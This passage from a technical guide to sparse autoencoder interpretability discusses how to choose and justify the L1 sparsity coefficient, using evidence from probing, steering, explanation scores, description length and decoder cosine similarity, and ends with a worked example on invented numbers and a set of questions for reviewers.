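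A latent can also fail to distinguish two meanings of a word. Minegishi and colleagues ran 1,112 pairs of sentences through GPT-2 small. Both sentences in a pair contained the same word, with the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" meaning the universe or a gap. They checked whether the most active latent on the word was the same in both sentences. ReLU SAEs trained with L1 had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK SAEs, even though the newer designs aim for better reconstruction at a given L0.

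This ranking is weak evidence that L1 separates meanings better. The F1 score treats "same meaning, same latent" as the correct detection, so an SAE that uses one latent for "space" in every sentence would score 0.67 without distinguishing any meanings. The ranking also compares kinds of SAE, so it doesn't show what changing λ would do.

### Why the tests disagree

Automated explanation mostly tests whether a latent fires for a clear reason. It rarely catches a latent that fails to fire when its concept is present, because few random passages contain any particular concept. Probing penalises missed cases much more, since the concept is usually common in the labelled data.

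Suppose a concept appears in 1% of passages. A latent in a sparse SAE fires on half of those passages and nowhere else, while a latent in a dense SAE fires on 90% of them but also on 10% of all other passages. For the explanation test, assume that the description names the concept, that the two strongest examples contain it, and that the latent's other activations are about equally strong.

| | Latent in the sparse SAE | Latent in the dense SAE |
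|---|---|---|
| Passages with the concept that activate it | 50% | 90% |
| Other passages that activate it | 0% | 10% |
| Share of its active passages that contain the concept | 100% | 8% |
| Expected explanation score | 99.6% | 80% |
| Accuracy as a probe, with the concept in half the texts | 75% | 90% |

The sparse latent has a nearly perfect explanation score, even though it misses half the cases. The dense latent makes a better probe, but only one in twelve of the passages that activate it contains the concept. The explanation score matters more to someone browsing the dictionary for ideas, while probe performance matters more to someone who needs to detect a concept reliably.

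The number of latents in a probe also matters. A probe with 16 latents can combine a general latent with several specific ones that have absorbed part of its feature, which a one-latent probe can't do. This may be one reason the first-letter latents did best at an L0 below 100, while the probes in *Sparse but Wrong* did best near 200.

Probes can even use latents that have no clear connection to the concept. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to detect the phrase "living room". The eight latents that differed most between texts with and without the phrase included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. A probe using only the most relevant latent worked better on texts that differed from the training data.

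### Steering

A researcher steers a language model with an SAE by increasing one latent's activation, or adding its decoder direction to the model's activations, while the model generates text. If the latent represents baseball, the text should turn to baseball and still make sense. AxBench, the usual benchmark, uses a language model to rate the text from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. SAEs did poorly when AxBench came out, scoring well below simple prompting.

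*Sparse but Wrong* conjectures that overly sparse SAEs help explain these results. If a latent mixes several correlated features, increasing it activates all of them together, possibly in a combination that never occurs in training. For example, a token can't be about a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. A latent may also contain the negative of an unrelated feature, and that negative might not represent anything in the model. The conjecture is plausible but untested. Testing it would require steering with SAEs that differ only in L0 and choosing the latents by the same method each time.

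Some later results don't fit the conjecture well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that the SAEs behind AxBench's disappointing scores had a high L0, though it could still be below the probing peak of 200. They used labelled data to choose latents from Gemma Scope and came close to matching LoRA fine-tuning, but not prompting. Both sparse and dense SAEs could steer the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer and finds that steering does not consistently improve or worsen with L0.

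Poor choice of latents could be a bigger problem for steering than L0. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five kinds, 18 of them ReLU, on three language models. Average steering scores were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, but rose to between 0.29 and 0.40 when they selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

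They also tested whether SAEs with better automated explanations steer better. At an L0 of about 50, explanation and steering scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, the only statistically significant result. The correlation was 0.35 at an L0 of 80, 0.18 at both 160 and 320, −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. Each correlation comes from 15 SAEs across three language models, so it may partly reflect differences between the models. The results show that explanation scores are a poor guide to steering in dense SAEs, but not which L0 steers best.

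*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares an L1 autoencoder with an otherwise identical one that has an L2 penalty, which shrinks activations but rarely makes them exactly zero. Both could move the model's internal representation toward a chosen class, but the L1 version caused less unwanted movement relative to the other classes on all three language models and at both coefficients tested. This supports having some sparsity, but two coefficients are too few to show how much is best.

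### Cleaner latents or mixtures

The argument for a stronger penalty is that sparser latents are more interpretable. Automated explanation scores and the high precision of first-letter latents at low L0 support this. Probes also improve as a very dense SAE is made sparser, but in BatchTopK SAEs they get worse again below an L0 of about 200.

*Sparse but Wrong* attributes the decline at low L0 to mixing. The synthetic experiments show that mixing can happen, and the probing results are what one would expect if it also happens in language models. But dropped features and absorption would also hurt the probes, so these results don't prove that mixing is the cause. Training a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction would help narrow down the cause. If that probe also fails, the SAE has probably dropped the concept. If it succeeds while probes on a few latents fail, the SAE has kept the information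 but spread it over many latents or mixed it with other features.

A latent can also be both easier to describe and less accurate. If a latent for French poetry picks up a small amount of a correlated feature, its strongest examples may still all be French poems. Human raters and automated explanations would probably miss the change, so good explanation scores at low L0 don't rule out mixing. Steering with the latent could still have side effects.

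The evidence justifies caution about a very low L0 in L1 SAEs, but it doesn't establish an exact lower limit. SAEBench found more absorption in its sparser L1 SAEs, and its best one-latent probes came from L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200. *Sparse but Wrong* found a peak near an L0 of 200, but only in BatchTopK SAEs of one width on two small language models. The peak for an L1 SAE could be elsewhere, because weak activations inflate its L0 and merging features lowers the L1 penalty.

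## Picking a coefficient and justifying the choice

A given model and layer may have no single correct λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0, which depends on how many features the activations contain. Chaudhry and colleagues describe sparsity in interpretability as a design choice that balances readable latents against reconstruction. Both views could be partly right. Some L0 values are probably too low for any purpose, but that usually leaves several others, and the choice among them depends on what the SAE is for.

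### Defaults, bands and floors

The simplest choice is a default. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used λ = 5 for three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The team tuned the learning rate and training length but reported no sweep of λ. A sweep would have taken a lot of compute with SAEs this large, and a fixed λ let them compare runs by training loss. They found that SAEs with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable latents, but they said other coefficients may well be better.

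Training loss can't determine the choice of λ, because the lowest achievable loss always falls as λ falls, so a default needs checking against other measures. Three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with λ = 5 had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2%, 35% and 65% of their latents were dead, leaving about 12 million live latents in the largest SAE.

Defaults for different kinds of SAE aren't interchangeable either. In notes from January 2025, Anthropic suggests a default of 20 for JumpReLU SAEs, where an active latent adds at most 20 to the loss. If features are perpendicular, a JumpReLU SAE with this default keeps those stronger than about 4.5, while an L1 SAE keeps those stronger than 2.5 with λ = 5 and those stronger than 10 with λ = 20.

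Another common rule is to aim for an L0 within a range, such as the 20 to 100 that Burget mentions. This limits how many latents someone has to inspect per token and rules out very dense SAEs. But several coefficients may give an L0 in that range, as λ = 0.08 and 0.15 both did in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*.

Low L0 values are common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of SAEs that appear both in SAELens and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most were below 100, whereas their own tests suggest an L0 of about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Their survey counts each SAE separately, so a release with hundreds of them has a large influence. That people publish SAEs with low L0 isn't evidence that low values work best. Joseph Bloom says that he and others used to recommend 20 to 100, but in a reply to Burget he warned against copying the number uncritically,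 since the true L0 could be very high.

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) sets L0 in proportion to dictionary width. Its TopK SAEs activate 2% of their latents on each token, from 82 of 4,096 for GPT-2 medium to 410 of 20,480 for Llama 4 Scout. This rule is easy to apply across models, but doubling the width also doubles L0, even though a wider dictionary doesn't put more features into the activation.

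A third rule is to set a minimum for explained variance or loss recovered and pick the sparsest SAE that meets it. This guards against choosing an SAE that discards too much of what the language model uses. The minimum itself still has to be justified, though, and 95% of loss recovered can correspond to very different increases in the language model's loss at different sites.

These rules can conflict on the same sweep. The table shows which of Anthropic's small-model SAEs, trained at λ = 2, 5 and 10, meet each rule.

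| Activations | L0 of 20 to 100 | At least 95% of loss recovered | At least 80% of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one-layer model | 2, 5, 10 | 2, 5 | 2, 5, 10 |
| Neurons, four-layer model | 5, 10 | 2 | 2, 5, 10 |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 2, 5 | 2 | 2, 5 |

For the neurons of the four-layer model, no tested value of λ meets both the L0 band and the floor on loss recovered. At λ = 2, the SAE recovers 96.8% of the loss but has an L0 of 264. At λ = 5, its L0 is 70, but it recovers only 92.9%.

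### Elbows and downstream peaks

Picking the coefficient at the elbow of a plot doesn't require a target, but the elbow's position depends on the plot's axes and range. The elbow is reasonable for deciding where to train more SAEs, but it only weakly justifies a final choice.

Choosing the SAE with the best score on a downstream test is closer to what most users want. The test has to resemble the intended use, because the best L0 differs between tests. Picking the highest score also makes the chosen SAE look better than it is. If five SAEs are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.015, the highest score will on average be about 0.017 above their true score.

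*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs and uses a validation set to choose the penalty's coefficient. It considers only coefficients whose SAEs reconstruct no worse than an SAE without the penalty, and picks the one with the highest average monosemanticity, a score for how consistently a latent responds to one kind of input. Neither criterion uses labels, so measures based on labels can still provide separate evidence about the chosen SAE.

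An L1 SAE can't use quite the same floor, because without the penalty nothing makes it sparse and it can reconstruct almost perfectly. Researchers have to choose the floor based on how they intend to use the SAE.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message has to identify the latent and give its strength. With D latents and B bits per strength, the length per token is at most about

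L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A lower L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same accuracy at a lower L0 usually takes a wider dictionary, which makes each latent longer to identify. The full method has five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable reconstruction error or spliced loss.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it.
3. Round the latent activations as coarsely as the limit allows.
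4. Calculate the description length from how often each rounded value occurs.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible 128-token text. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this SAE, but that comes from multiplying the 7 bits by log₂ D instead of adding them, as the formula does. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, so the paper's conclusion holds by a smaller margin.

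Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method with BatchTopK SAEs on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Denser, narrower SAEs learned small fragments, and sparser, wider ones learned something close to whole digits.

Description length is also less biased toward merged latents than L0 is. Suppose two features each appear on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. With two separate latents, recording which features are present takes 0.94 bits per input. Adding a third latent that replaces both when they appear together lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. If the features instead appear together on 5% of inputs, the third latent shortens the description to 0.86 bits. The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only when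 the features are associated strongly enough.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that minimizing description length can't choose L0 at a given width, because the method needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. This is a serious problem for a sweep of λ, where every SAE has a different error. One could instead accept any SAE whose error is below a set limit. But at a fixed width, the number of bits per active latent, B + log₂ D, hardly changes, so the method would nearly always pick the sparsest SAE that qualifies, which is the same as using a floor on reconstruction quality.

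The method is more useful for choosing between widths. Gao and colleagues' formula for TopK SAEs on GPT-4 predicts about the same error for 32,768 latents at an L0 of 128 as for 131,072 latents at an L0 of 48. If each active latent's strength takes 7 bits, the first SAE needs 2,816 bits per token to record its active latents and the second needs 1,152. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training enough SAEs for such comparisons may take a lot of compute.

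### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a test that needs no labels and no new text. It measures how much the decoder directions overlap. With h latents whose decoder directions are d₁ to dₕ, the measure is

c_dec = 2 / (h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum covers every pair of different latents. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between two latents.

Mixing raises c_dec because latents that share an ingredient point in more similar directions. Suppose all features are perpendicular, so a correct dictionary has a c_dec of zero. Now let each latent pick up some of a common feature g:

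dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

Here fᵢ is the latent's own feature and γᵢ is the amount of g mixed in. The cosine between two such latents is γᵢγⱼ. If both have γ = 0.3, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.09. Taking absolute values means a negative component of g counts too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this argument to prove that a dictionary with this mixing has a higher c_dec than the correct one.

On synthetic data with 50 features, c_dec averaged over five seeds was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve. The minimum stayed near the true L0 when the features overlapped because they shared only 40 dimensions. For SAEs with 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the expected L0 for the features that fit.

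The curves from language models were less clear. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, BatchTopK SAEs had a distinct minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values, which included its minimum. In both models, the elbow just before the sharp rise was near an L0 of 200, where probing performance also peaked. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and closer to 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

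Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and advise using it together with downstream tests. They think the case for it is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, where labelled data for probing may not exist.

#### What c_dec can miss

When a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, many decoder directions overlap even without mixing. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.017 for Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions. If every latent contained a shared feature with γ = 0.1, c_dec would rise only to about 0.019. With γ = 0.2, it would reach 0.040. If only a tenth of the latents contained the feature with γ = 0.2, just 1% of pairs would be affected and c_dec would barely change. c_dec is therefore good at detecting a feature mixed into most latents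 but can easily miss mixing within small groups.

A useless dictionary can have a very low c_dec. For example, a dictionary could fill 32,768 latents by repeating each of 2,304 perpendicular directions about 14 times. Nearly every pair would be perpendicular, so c_dec would be about 0.0004, far below the value for random directions.

The true features may also overlap. In one of Chaudhry and colleagues' synthetic datasets, all features share a component and a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.9, so a correct dictionary would have a c_dec near 0.9. Because c_dec ignores the encoder, it also can't detect latents that have good directions but fire on the wrong inputs, like the two in Bal's rerun.

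A related check in *Sparse but Wrong* projects the activations onto the decoder directions and plots a histogram of the results. More mixing should widen the central hump by producing more moderately large projections, both positive and negative. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hump was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, where some latents seemed cleaner and others more mixed, but a second hump appeared at high projection values.

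#### Using c_dec during training

Finding the minimum of c_dec normally takes a full sweep, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find it within a single run. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 slightly and estimates whether c_dec has risen or fallen, using an average over ten steps. It adds a small bias to the estimated slope so that L0 keeps falling where the curve is flat, then uses the Adam optimiser to update L0.

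This procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The curve is nearly flat just above the best L0, and c_dec is noisy and slow to respond, so the procedure can easily push L0 too low. It would be harder still to use with an L1 penalty, because L0 itself takes time to respond to λ.

#### Whether it applies to L1 SAEs

No one appears to have published a test of whether c_dec finds a good L0 for L1 SAEs. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the overlap between decoder directions, but they use it to describe the dictionaries, not to choose L0.

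I expect c_dec to rise at high λ in L1 SAEs too. But an L1 penalty favours some mixing at every λ, so the curve might have a gentler elbow or none. Weak activations could also put the elbow at a higher L0. A sweep of L1 SAEs on the 50-feature data would be a quick first test.

The average over pairs of latents should exclude dead latents, since their directions may be close to random and their number can change with λ. The dictionary width, layer and training length should stay the same across the sweep. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, but a random sample of 3,000 latents gives about 4.5 million, enough for a good estimate of the average.

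### A worked choice

The numbers below are invented. They describe five L1 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on 768-dimensional activations normalized to Anthropic's scale. "Probing F1" is the average F1 score of one-latent probes across a set of labelled concepts.

| λ | L0 | Loss increase | Probing F1 | Live latents | c_dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 99% | 0.030 |
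| 2 | 170 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 99% | 0.029 |
| 4 | 85 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.030 |
| 8 | 38 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 97% | 0.033 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 91% | 0.047 |

The simple rules disagree here. The default of 5 is closest to λ = 4, and the band of 20 to 100 allows 4 or 8. With the loss increase limited to 0.10, choosing by either sparsity or description length gives λ = 4. The elbow is at λ = 4 if the L0 axis is linear and at 8 if it is logarithmic. The probing score is highest at λ = 2.

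A more careful choice takes six steps:

1. **Rule out broken runs.** Look for dominated points, many dead latents, or an L0 that is still changing at the end of training. All five runs pass, though the one at λ = 16 has lost some latents.
2. **Set a fidelity floor from the intended use.** Decide how much damage to the language model is acceptable before looking at the downstream scores, so that a favourite run can't influence the limit.
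3. **Rule out an L0 that is clearly too low.** At λ = 16, c_dec jumps and probing drops sharply, so this run should go. At λ = 8 both changes are small. Since c_dec is untested on L1 SAEs, it shouldn't eliminate that run by itself.
4. **Run the downstream test on the survivors.** The scores at λ = 1, 2 and 4 are within 0.02 of one another, well under Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for a similar test, so these three are effectively tied.
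5. **Read a blind sample of latents.** Have someone shuffle latents from the remaining SAEs and hide which SAE each came from.
6. **Keep one neighbour on each side.** Repeat the main analysis with the next lower and next higher λ.

The blind sample should contain live latents chosen at random, and should show weak activations as well as strong ones. Templeton and colleagues warn that the latents they present as examples have unusually simple interpretations and don't represent the rest. Their scoring scale is a useful starting point. It runs from 0, for a latent that has nothing to do with the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the part that activates it. They used Claude 3 Opus to score the latents, which makes larger samples practical.

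Small samples of latents can't distinguish similar SAEs. If about 70% of latents are clear in each of two SAEs, and a reader rates 50 from each, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 9 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with reasonable confidence takes at least 170 latents per SAE.

#### Circuit tracing

A circuit explains how latents in one layer affect later latents and the model's output, so anything the SAE leaves out is missing from the explanation. The usual remedy is to add the SAE's error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calculates this error on the original input and holds it fixed, so the model gives its original outputs with the SAEs in place.

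Adding the SAE's error back keeps the model's behaviour intact, but it can hide a poor SAE. In Anthropic's extreme example, an SAE has no latents, so the circuit would be small and complete but consist entirely of unexplained errors. The fidelity floor should therefore apply to the loss increase measured without adding the error back.

Circuits also often cover many layers. If the damage simply added up, SAEs like the one at λ = 4 would raise the loss by 1.0 over ten layers, compared with 0.5 at λ = 2. Limiting the increase to 0.05 per layer leaves λ = 1 and λ = 2. I would choose 2 because it has 45% fewer active latents per token than 1, and every active latent is a possible part of the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, and between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example still have a nonzero attribution score, which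 estimates a latent's effect on the output.

#### Concept detection

For concept detection, whether a latent fires on the right texts matters more than the loss increase. λ = 1, 2 and 4 tie on average F1, so I'd choose 4, which has half as many active latents as λ = 2. But average F1 doesn't show the balance between precision and recall, and a higher L0 favours recall, as in *SynthSAEBench*. If missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, λ = 2 may therefore be better.

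The final F1 score should come from concepts that played no part in choosing λ. Otherwise, it will probably be slightly too high.

#### Manual browsing

Someone browsing latents for ideas has to read the ones active on each token, so an L0 of 38 is much more convenient than 85. A loss increase of 0.22 may be acceptable if they will later check the ideas another way. Suppose a blind reader finds 78 of 100 latents clear at λ = 8 and 64 of 100 at λ = 4. The difference is a little more than twice its standard error, which is decent evidence for 8. If the two samples looked equally clear, I'd choose 4, since the sparser SAE is more likely to miss features.

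The same sweep can therefore justify λ = 2, 4 or 8, depending on the use. A team with all three uses might keep all three SAEs, but it should not trace a circuit with one and describe the latents from another as if the two SAEs had the same latents.

#### Checking the neighbours

If the choice is λ = 4, the neighbours are 2 and 8. A finding that holds in the SAEs trained at all three values probably doesn't depend much on λ. A finding that appears only at λ = 4 may still be real, but it should be reported as appearing only there.

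Latents have no shared numbering across SAEs, so comparing them requires matching their decoder directions. Even SAEs that differ only in their random seed match imperfectly. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched the latents of three ReLU SAEs with an L0 of about 128, trained on the image model CLIP, and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.525 between matched latents. Delisle and Tan found that nearly all of the 50 most important latents reappeared in L1 SAEs, so much of the disagreement may come from less important ones.

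Two SAEs trained with different seeds at the chosen λ provide the right baseline. If they match at 0.53 and the SAEs at λ = 4 and λ = 8 match at 0.51, changing λ has had little effect beyond the ordinary variation between seeds. If the SAEs at λ = 4 and λ = 8 match at only 0.35, changing λ has changed the dictionary substantially.

### What to ask about a reported λ

A reviewer who reads that a team "used an L1 coefficient of 5" should ask:

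- **What was the scale?** Templeton and colleagues note that their coefficient means something only with their normalisation. The form of the loss and any warm-up matter too.
- **What did the coefficient produce?** The answer should include L0, the loss increase and the share of live latents on the layer the paper studies.
- **Which other values did the team try?** A choice from five runs with a rule set in advance is more convincing than one run with an explanation added afterwards.
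- **Did the test that selected λ also provide the main result?** If so, the team should repeat the result on new data or with a different measure.
- **Does the result hold at neighbouring values and with another seed?** This matters most for claims about one particular latent.
- **Does the paper conclude that something is absent?** Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a feature, and weaker still if the team tried only one λ.
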